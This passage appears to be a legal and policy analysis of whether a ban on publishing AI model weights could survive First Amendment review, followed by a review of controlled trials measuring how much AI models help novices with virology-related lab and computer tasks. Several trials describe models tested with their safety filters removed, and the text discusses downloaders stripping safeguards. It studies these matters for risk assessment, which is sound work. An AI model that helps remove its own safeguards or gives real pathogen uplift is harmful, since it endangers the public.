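Even if the September ruling stands, it would give the government only limited help in defending a ban on publishing weights. The department was deciding what to buy for itself, and a government has much more freedom in choosing what to buy than in forbidding a company to publish.

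### Adversaries, technical claims and haste

In TikTok and Twitter, as in Humanitarian Law Project, the government predicted what a foreign adversary would do. In TikTok, China also had legal power over the company that held the data, so the Court could see how the app might lead to the harm. In a case about model weights, the developer would normally be American, and the adversary would be someone who might download the model. The government could name groups or states that have sought biological weapons, but it would still have to explain why it expected them to use this model. Lin's ruling suggests that distrust of the developer would not adequately replace that explanation.

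Roberts justified deference partly on the ground that information about foreign threats is hard to get. That was true of the intelligence in Twitter but not of the main claim in Michael's memo, which was about how a piece of software works. People who knew the software refuted that claim under oath. Much of the case for banning a model's release would consist of technical claims like this one, such as whether downloaders can remove the model's safeguards or whether it is more capable than models already available. The developer can test these claims and bring its own experts, so a judge has less reason to rely on the government's word.

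The government also spent very different amounts of time on the two decisions. By the time Congress passed the TikTok law, officials had studied the app for years and had tried to negotiate a milder solution. Gorsuch relied on those negotiations when he accepted that no milder measure would work. The officials who designated Anthropic announced their conclusion first, then wrote down their reasons over a weekend and two working days. If the government banned one developer's weights soon after a public quarrel with it, and left equally capable open-weight models alone, a judge would have similar grounds for suspicion. A new model can appear with little warning, and a government that studied it for years would act too late. The government could guard against that suspicion by assessing all models in the same way, whoever makes them, and by recording which milder measures it considered before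 it acted.

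## Whether the size of a harm can make up for its low probability

A government defending a ban on publishing model weights might admit that a biological attack is unlikely. It could still argue that even a small chance of a pandemic justifies the ban because so many people might die. American courts once accepted this kind of argument in a case about communists. They have since restricted it heavily but have not entirely abandoned it.

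### Learned Hand's formula

In 1949 a federal jury in New York convicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to conspire to teach or advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors charged them with organizing a party to spread this doctrine, not with planning a particular uprising. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether their teaching posed a "clear and present danger", a phrase the Supreme Court had used for dangerous speech since World War I.

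Hand (1950), in *United States v. Dennis et al*, wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. His opinion contains no equation, but one can write the test as an inequality. The government may restrict the speech if

*P* × *L* > *B*

where *P* is the probability that the speech leads to the harm, *L* is the size of the harm, and *B* is what free speech loses from the restriction. Hand had used the same letters three years earlier in a case about a runaway barge, to decide when an owner had been careless.

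He deliberately wrote "improbability" where earlier judges had spoken of remoteness. He reasoned that if two evils are equally likely, it is irrational to prevent the immediate one and tolerate the later one. Delay mattered to him only because something might check the harm in the meantime, and because guesses about the distant future are less reliable.

Hand also distinguished the probability of the harm, a question of fact that evidence can settle, from whether the discounted harm outweighs the loss of speech, which is a choice between conflicting interests. Two judges who agreed on every number could therefore still disagree about the result.

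In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula, but only three other justices joined his opinion, so it lacked a majority. He wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected probability of success as the test, because even a doomed revolt would do serious damage. He voted to uphold the convictions even though the defendants had attempted no revolution between 1945 and 1948.

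Hand and Vinson cited the party's strict discipline, communist takeovers in other countries and tension with the Soviet Union as evidence of danger. Neither estimated a probability, and Vinson conceded that the standard was not a neat mathematical formula. According to the University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*, Hand apparently still preferred the approach of his 1917 opinion in the Masses case, which protected speech more strongly, but felt bound to follow the Supreme Court.

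### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose that publishing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works:

1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

Many people would accept a restriction on publication that saved 1,000 lives, but a ban would save that many in expectation only if it removed the whole risk. In the earlier notation, the right value for *P* is *p*₁ − *p*_b, the chance of an attack with publication minus the chance under a ban. If thieves or foreign developers would keep the chance at 0.8 in 10,000 even under a ban, the ban would prevent 200 expected deaths.

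Suppose a forecaster says the attack could kill all eight billion people. A one-in-10,000 chance then means 800,000 expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. If the forecaster also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born in later centuries, *L* can reach many trillions. A large enough *L* satisfies the inequality for any *B* and any *P* above zero. Since nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero, a government that may pick *L* freely can use the inequality to justify suppressing anything, including a microbiology textbook or a political movement that might one day start a nuclear war.

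Small probabilities are also very hard to estimate. If competent experts put the chance of the ten-million-death attack anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in ten million, the expected deaths range from 10,000 to one, and the outcome of the case depends on which expert the judge believes. Publication might also prevent catastrophes. If the same weights had a one-in-10,000 chance of helping scientists stop a natural pandemic that would have killed ten million people, the expected lives saved would offset the expected deaths from an equally likely attack.

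Ignoring a real one-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths would still be a mistake, and engineers don't ignore such risks when they design dams or nuclear reactors. But the formula has no rule for how much evidence a government needs for the numbers it puts in.

### How later decisions restricted the formula

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, told a rally in the 1960s that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the federal government kept suppressing white people. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may not forbid people to advocate lawbreaking unless they aim to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed. Under this rule, intent, imminence and likelihood are all required, however large the harm would be. For example, people may advocate a revolution that would take place at some later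 date, even a very bloody one.

The Court did not overrule Dennis. It said in a footnote that Dennis had rested on the same principle, which is hard to believe because Vinson had refused to require either immediacy or a real chance of success.

Two years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled for the newspapers in a short unsigned opinion, holding only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The test that lawyers usually quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable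 damage" to the country.

Justice William Brennan objected to any order based on "surmise or conjecture". He would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He considered that modern weapons might justify suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust", even in peacetime. So the size of the harm mattered to Brennan too, but the government still had to prove that the harm would follow.

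White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he thought the government's burden was too heavy to meet, at least without a law from Congress authorizing orders against publication. He added that he would readily uphold criminal convictions on facts that did not justify stopping publication in advance. A statute that punished companies for releasing dangerous weights would fit his approach better than a court order against one developer. The threat of prison would probably deter most American companies, though prosecuting one that released its weights anyway would not undo the release.

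Mark and Scher find no clear precedent that a speculative risk, even an existential one, can justify a prior restraint, although in 1979 a trial judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. They expect courts to demand hard evidence before allowing a classic prior restraint on AI research.

Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted Hand's formula in his 1976 opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*. A judge had restricted news reports before a trial for the murder of six members of one family. Brennan's concurrence recounts that the state's highest court upheld a restraint because it saw a "clear and present danger" to the defendant's right to an impartial jury. To apply Hand's formula, Burger examined the likely publicity, the other ways of protecting the trial, and how well the order would work. He found the prediction of how publicity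 would affect jurors speculative. The trial judge had not shown that alternatives such as moving the trial would fail, and in a town of 850 people rumors would have spread even if the newspapers printed nothing.

The press won under the same formula that courts had used to uphold the communists' convictions, mainly because Burger asked for evidence about each part of it. His question about whether the order would work, applied to a ban on weights, is a question about *p*_b.

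Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court addressed who decides whether the danger exists. Virginia had fined a newspaper publisher $500 for accurately reporting that a state commission was investigating a judge. Virginia's highest court admitted that the record contained no facts showing a danger to the courts, but it relied on the legislature's judgment that such disclosures were dangerous. In *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), Burger wrote that when a law restricts speech, judges may not let a legislature's findings replace their own inquiry. A court must itself assess how imminent and how large the danger is, weigh the harm and its likelihood against the need for free expression, and consider whether other measures would work. More than 40 states with similar commissions had managed without criminal penalties for outsiders who disclosed their proceedings.

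Landmark is in tension with Turner and Humanitarian Law Project, in which the Court gave considerable weight to the forecasts of Congress and the executive. The cases can be partly reconciled because Virginia had offered little more than assertion, about a danger that judges understand better than legislators do. But a developer would cite Landmark against any statute that simply declared open weights a threat to national security.

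The Supreme Court went further against balancing in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), which struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government had argued that a category of speech should lose First Amendment protection if its costs to society outweigh its value. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "startling and dangerous", and the Harvard Law Review's *Categorical Exclusions* (2010) treats his rejection of it as central to the decision. According to the case's syllabus, speech does not have to survive "an ad hoc balancing of relative social costs and benefits" to be protected. The categories that lack protection, such as fraud and incitement, are ones that have historically lacked it.

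*Animal Porn and Constitution* (2010), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, objects that the historical test is circular, and that when history gives no answer the Court does the same balancing that Roberts condemned. The criticism has some force, but Stevens still makes it very hard for a government to argue that weights useful for making pathogens fall outside the First Amendment merely because they are dangerous. The government would have to defend the ban under strict or intermediate scrutiny. The number of possible deaths would help show that its interest was compelling, but it would need separate evidence that publication makes those deaths more likely.

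### Imminence when a release cannot be undone

The usual reason for requiring imminence comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in Whitney v. California (1927) that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is more speech. This reasoning makes much more sense for a revolutionary pamphlet, whose readers may hear the other side before they act, than for technical help with a pathogen, which a counterargument can't undo.

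Delay also gives the authorities time to act. After a release, the police might catch a would-be attacker, suppliers might refuse a suspicious order, and health agencies might stockpile vaccines. These possibilities lower *P*, as Hand recognized. But none of these measures would retrieve the weights, so no one can stop their spread after the release.

A court could ask how soon the weights will be irreversibly published, instead of how soon they will cause harm. Police can act against a bomb with a five-year timer without waiting until it is about to explode. The government's case for restricting weights is weaker, because the bomb will explode unless somebody intervenes, while weights cause harm only if somebody decides to misuse them and succeeds. Nearly every publication is also irreversible, since nobody can recall a printed journal article or a popular book.

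Irreversibility is a good reason not to require the government to show that an attack is days away, but the government should still need evidence that an attack is likely enough to matter. No court has adopted this rule for published information. Humanitarian Law Project comes closest, since the government won without identifying an imminent attack. In Landmark, by contrast, Burger quoted an older statement that a danger "must immediately imperil".

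### Speech that helps criminals

Brandenburg's rule covers speech that urges people to break the law. A developer that publishes weights isn't urging anyone to do that, and if a court applied Brandenburg, the government would almost certainly lose for lack of intent. Publishing weights fits better under crime-facilitating speech, which gives people information they can use to commit a crime, whatever the speaker intends. The Supreme Court has never set out a general rule for such speech.

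The best-known case, Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), concerned Hit Man, a manual for contract killers that a man followed when he murdered three people in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the publisher, reasoning that Brandenburg protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions of this kind. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

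In his 2005 article Crime-Facilitating Speech, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that most such speech should be protected, because works like chemistry textbooks and news reports about security flaws help far more honest readers than criminals. He tentatively makes exceptions for speech to a few listeners whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals, and for speech with almost no lawful use. He would also allow restrictions on information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it has valuable lawful uses.

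This last exception keeps Hand's idea but confines it to the worst harms. A government could not use it to suppress a lock-picking guide by adding up thousands of possible burglaries. But a high threshold for *L* would not be enough to keep the exception narrow, because many ordinary biology papers could contribute something to a hypothetical plague. Courts would also have to ask how much the particular publication adds and how likely someone is to use it.

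### Catastrophic risk and precaution

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, was much more comfortable with the arithmetic. In a 1986 article he expanded Hand's formula to allow restrictions on speech when

*V* + *E* < *P* × *L* / (1 + *i*)ⁿ

*V* is the value of the suppressed speech, and *E* is the damage done by legal errors, such as suppressing harmless speech by mistake. The divisor discounts a harm *n* years away at an annual rate *i*. At five percent a year, a harm 20 years away counts for about 38 percent of its size. Hand would probably have objected, because he thought that caring less about a later evil of equal probability showed indifference to future generations.

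In his 2004 book Catastrophe, Posner applied similar reasoning to disasters such as bioterrorism and a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. For the experiment, he assumed an annual probability of one in ten million and valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which gives an expected cost of $60 million a year. He argued that governments neglect such risks because they are unfamiliar, and that reducing them might require limiting some civil liberties. His method requires a government to state its numbers, so opponents can challenge them. But he chose the one-in-ten-million probability for illustration, and a court would need a better reason to restrict someone's speech.

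Cass Sunstein, a law professor who has written on free speech and risk, is more wary of precaution in general. He argues in Laws of Fear (2005) that a rule of always avoiding the worst risk gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Forbidding a release may prevent an attack but also slow the research that would protect people from one. He also describes "probability neglect", people's tendency to react to how terrible an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. A vivid account of an engineered plague could easily lead a judge to neglect probability in this way.

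Even so, Sunstein defends a limited form of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms. In Worst-Case Scenarios (2007), he argues that it can make sense to give something up to keep one's options open. A developer that waits six months can still publish its model weights, but it cannot recall them once they are out. This reasoning supports a short delay for testing better than a permanent ban, under which the developer might never be able to publish.

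### Forecasts that were wrong

Civil libertarians reply that officials have often exaggerated the danger of speech, especially in wartime. Justice William O. Douglas, concurring in Brandenburg, wrote that the threats in the clear-and-present-danger cases were "often loud but always puny". Vinson himself, while upholding the convictions in Dennis, described the antidraft leaflets behind an earlier conviction as an "insubstantial gesture". Fornieri's summary of the case, *Dennis v. United States*, notes that Douglas and Justice Hugo Black warned in their dissents about the temptation to overreact in times of panic.

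The Pentagon Papers case is a better test of the government's predictions than Dennis, because the newspapers did publish and the results could be observed. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The prediction in Dennis is harder to judge because the government imprisoned the communists whose actions it was predicting, though few historians think they were close to starting a revolution.

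These failures, like the alarms about comic books that Scalia recalled in Brown, are weaker evidence about technical information, because most of the mistaken forecasts concerned the persuasive power of opinions or the effects of embarrassing disclosures. Mark and Scher describe a case in which the fear of publication was better founded. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made an error in their measurements, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Nobody can be sure that publication would have changed the German program, but it would have corrected the error. Szilard's group kept the secret voluntarily, so no court had to weigh the danger.

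### The H5N1 papers

The closest biological precedent also ended without an American court ruling. In 2011, two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) separately studied whether H5N1 bird flu could start spreading through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a modified virus that spread between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

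The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Federal health officials passed this recommendation on to the authors and editors as a nonbinding request. Both journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

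The board's reasoning resembled Hand's formula without the numbers. Nearly 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although the true rate was probably lower because mild cases often go uncounted. The ferret results suggested that a form of the virus might spread among people. The board had no estimate of how likely anyone was to copy the work for an attack, and it relied mainly on how terrible such a pandemic would be.

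Other experts, mostly flu researchers, disagreed at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought the details would help health agencies recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they saw no practical way to share the details only with selected scientists. Fouchier had already presented his main findings at a conference.

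The board reconsidered in March, after the authors had revised their papers and explained their results more fully. Fouchier made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air and that it spread less easily than many people had assumed. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. One member who voted no, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce this outcome.

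Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier had to get an export license from the Dutch government before Science published his paper in June, and he applied for it under protest. A Dutch court upheld the license requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the export rules covered the paper.

The board reversed itself in just over three months, partly because it had learned more about the virus and found partial publication impractical. A court ruling in December would have had to rely on an assessment that most of the board's members soon abandoned. But the experts had time to reconsider because the journals were willing to wait, and a developer racing its competitors may not be. The board could also propose removing a few passages and publishing the rest. Model weights have no passages to cut, so a developer would have to retrain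 the model to remove a dangerous ability and then test whether downloaders could restore it.

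## What controlled experiments show about biological uplift

When the American biosecurity board reviewed the H5N1 papers, it had no experimental evidence of how much the details would help someone copy the work. Researchers have begun to measure the uplift from AI models in controlled experiments, usually by comparing people who have a model and the internet with similar people who have only the internet.

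In 2024 the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with a model's help and plans others wrote with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and found that access to GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### The Active Site trial

The largest experiment to put people in a laboratory, which neither of those studies did, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the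 filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Active Site gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which supplies to use and how. The staff who graded the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

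The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about three times in four.

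The models appeared to help more on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. People with models also got further into the work. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

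After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI access cuts the success rate by about a quarter, and the high end that it multiplies the rate by more than two and a half. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. The pooled estimate uses much more of the data than the main result, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

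### What nine successes can and cannot show

The trial was too small for its main result to show that the models did not help, because only nine people in total completed the core tasks.

The observed difference between the groups is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. To find out which true differences would fit these data, start with each group separately. Four successes out of 77 are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.0 to 12.6 percent. Five out of 76 are compatible with 2.8 to 14.5 percent. A standard formula, Newcombe's method, combines the two ranges into one for the difference:

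lower limit = −1.4 − √[(5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²] = −9.9 points

upper limit = −1.4 + √[(12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²] = +6.9 points

This range includes zero, so the models may have had no effect. It also includes a gain of 6.6 points, which would have doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That gain is barely inside the range, and a cruder formula, which works poorly with so few successes, would exclude it by putting the upper limit at 6.1 points. But the interval that Hong and colleagues give for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which easily includes a doubling and also includes a large drop.

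A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Active Site assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given it a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than it expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a formula commonly used to plan such trials, a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would have required roughly 350 people per group.

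The finding of "no significant effect" in this trial is weak evidence that there was no effect, just as silence from a smoke detector that goes off in only 36 percent of fires is weak evidence that nothing is burning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that at such low success rates, one or two people can change the result. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the other group.

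The trial did rule out a very large effect. If the models had helped as much as the trial's planners assumed, about 31 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. So mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory. Someone planning an attack would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, and the trial did not test those steps.

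Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and Hong and colleagues describe them as pilot-sized, short or both. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a human protein, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five using the internet alone. The group with the model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was far too small to be conclusive, since even four successes in one group against one in the other would not have been significant.

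### Why the models did not help more

The usual explanation for Active Site's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. The trial offers some support for this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models also became less convinced that the models were helping.

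But the models also gave bad advice, and a later analysis suggests that this mattered more than it first seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA-assembly task. Before starting that task at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

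According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 77 people in the model group used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The original study had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Since only 12 people made the right product, the original count made most of the failures seem to happen at the bench. If all 12 were among those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

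The 41 percent figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who can choose the right DNA may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, poor hands-on technique was clearly not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

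The way participants used the models may also have limited their results. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a failed experiment can be easier to diagnose from a photograph than from a beginner's description. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better in the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues suspect that using a model well in a laboratory takes skill that a four-hour introduction did not provide.

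### Tasks on a computer

Experiments done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single longer task, either with models or with only the internet. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those Active Site used.

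Novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without models and a little over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure is higher, at 4.16 times, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, because it is an odds ratio. Applied to a success rate of 5 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives a rate of about 18 percent. The interval is far from 1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

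One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent must pick out all the correct ones, so even experts score low. Novices with only the internet averaged 5.1 percent, novices with models 27.7 percent and expert virologists 22.2 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

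Models didn't help with every set. In one long virology problem, novices scored 58 percent without models and 53 percent with them, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable. Still, it shows how uplift depends on what the comparison group has, since a model helps less when people already have the right paper.

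The novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone got 49 percent right, and novices using models got 25 percent. The novices apparently ignored good advice or did not know how to ask for it. An uplift experiment therefore measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and both may improve.

### What benchmarks measure

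Much of the alarm about AI and biology comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests run on models without human participants. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Scores have kept rising. An unofficial online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, says the model scored 57.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1 percent for experts (Section 2).

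Newer benchmarks test whether models can perform tasks as well as recall facts. *ABC-Bench* (2026) combines biology with programming, and the leading models match or beat experts on it. Its developers also had an older OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, and the robot used them to assemble DNA.

Models look less capable in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which asks them to design complete experiments for copying and combining DNA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 percent of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. Its failed answers typically looked complete and well reasoned, but contained mistakes that only someone who already knew the subject would notice. A beginner following such a plan could easily lose weeks, much as Active Site's participants did with the wrong pieces of DNA.

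Benchmarks are quick and cheap enough to run on every new model, but they cannot measure uplift directly because they have no comparison group. The models that beat virologists on troubleshooting questions in early 2025 were among those that Active Site's participants used that summer, with no clear effect on how many participants finished. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, makes the related point that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

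### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic publishes the results of its experiments in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of this type found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

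Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in two written trials with biologists who had doctorates but no experience with weapons. In the first, participants wrote a virology protocol, and graders counted its critical failures. According to *Section 2*, the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Participants with models did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

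Mythos Preview was probably more useful than its predecessors, but the results are noisy. Biologists who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was the newer of the two and outscored many experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Chance or differences between the participants may explain this, as well as part of Mythos Preview's lead.

In the second trial, participants had to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same summary, no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both much improved by the model's help and credibly executable. The model tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably identify which ideas would work.

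Anthropic has become more worried since then. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training but could not replace rare experts. These are a company's assessments of its own products. They draw on test scores and expert opinion as well as trials, so they are not measurements of uplift in the way Active Site's results are.

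### Novices or experts

Critics of the existing trials argue that most study the wrong people. A beginner may need more help than even a very good model can give, whereas someone with a biology degree may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, which models are best suited to supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognize a bad answer. If so, a trial with novices could find no uplift while the danger from trained people was already growing.

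Others focus on novices because there are so many more of them. Very few people have the training to make a dangerous virus, and hardly any of those want to. If a model let ordinary people make one, there would be far more potential attackers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a trained biologist's from 10 to 15 percent. The relative increase is 100 percent for the beginner and 50 percent for the biologist. But if 1,000 beginners and 10 biologists try, the model adds 0.1 expected successes among the beginners and 0.5 among the biologists. The relative increase that most trials report can therefore be misleading without the starting chance of success and the number of people who would try, and no uplift experiment can measure the latter.

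Experts are also harder to study. Active Site defined a novice as someone with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and people who meet that definition are similar enough to compare. Two virologists may differ greatly in what they already know, so a trial would need more of them, and they are scarce and expensive. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on experience with the Active Site trial, recommends starting now to pilot designs for measuring expert uplift. No published trial appears to have measured expert uplift in a laboratory, where it would be most useful to know whether experts gain more than novices.

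### Knowledge or hands-on skill

People who doubt the danger usually give the most weight to laboratory trials, because an attacker has to make the pathogen, not just describe it. They think that Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge that was never the main obstacle, and that Active Site's modest laboratory results better reflect the actual danger.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They point out that thousands of students learn basic laboratory work every year, some in high school, and argue that the simplest route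 to misuse needs only these basic skills.

Active Site's results partly support them. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it depends on touch and judgment, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. It is less clear that basic skills are enough. In the same laboratory, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they worked with harmless materials and had all the supplies at hand. They had only eight weeks, however, and a determined attacker could take longer.

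The most important implication of the SecureBio and RAND analysis is that knowledge and skill are not entirely separate obstacles, because a model that gives correct instructions also reduces how much troubleshooting a beginner has to do. Some failures that looked like clumsiness in the laboratory began with a wrong answer, and better models can prevent those. They are less likely to help when a user does not recognize that a sample is contaminated.

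### Results about last year's models

Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the researchers published their results in February 2026. By then the companies had released stronger models. A trial of this length takes months to prepare and months to analyze, and METR says such studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. GovAI suggests running one every six months and says the main barrier is a shortage of people who can organize them, not the cost.

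As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the American AI developer's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Until such results appear, estimates of what current models add in a laboratory have to be extrapolated from older models.

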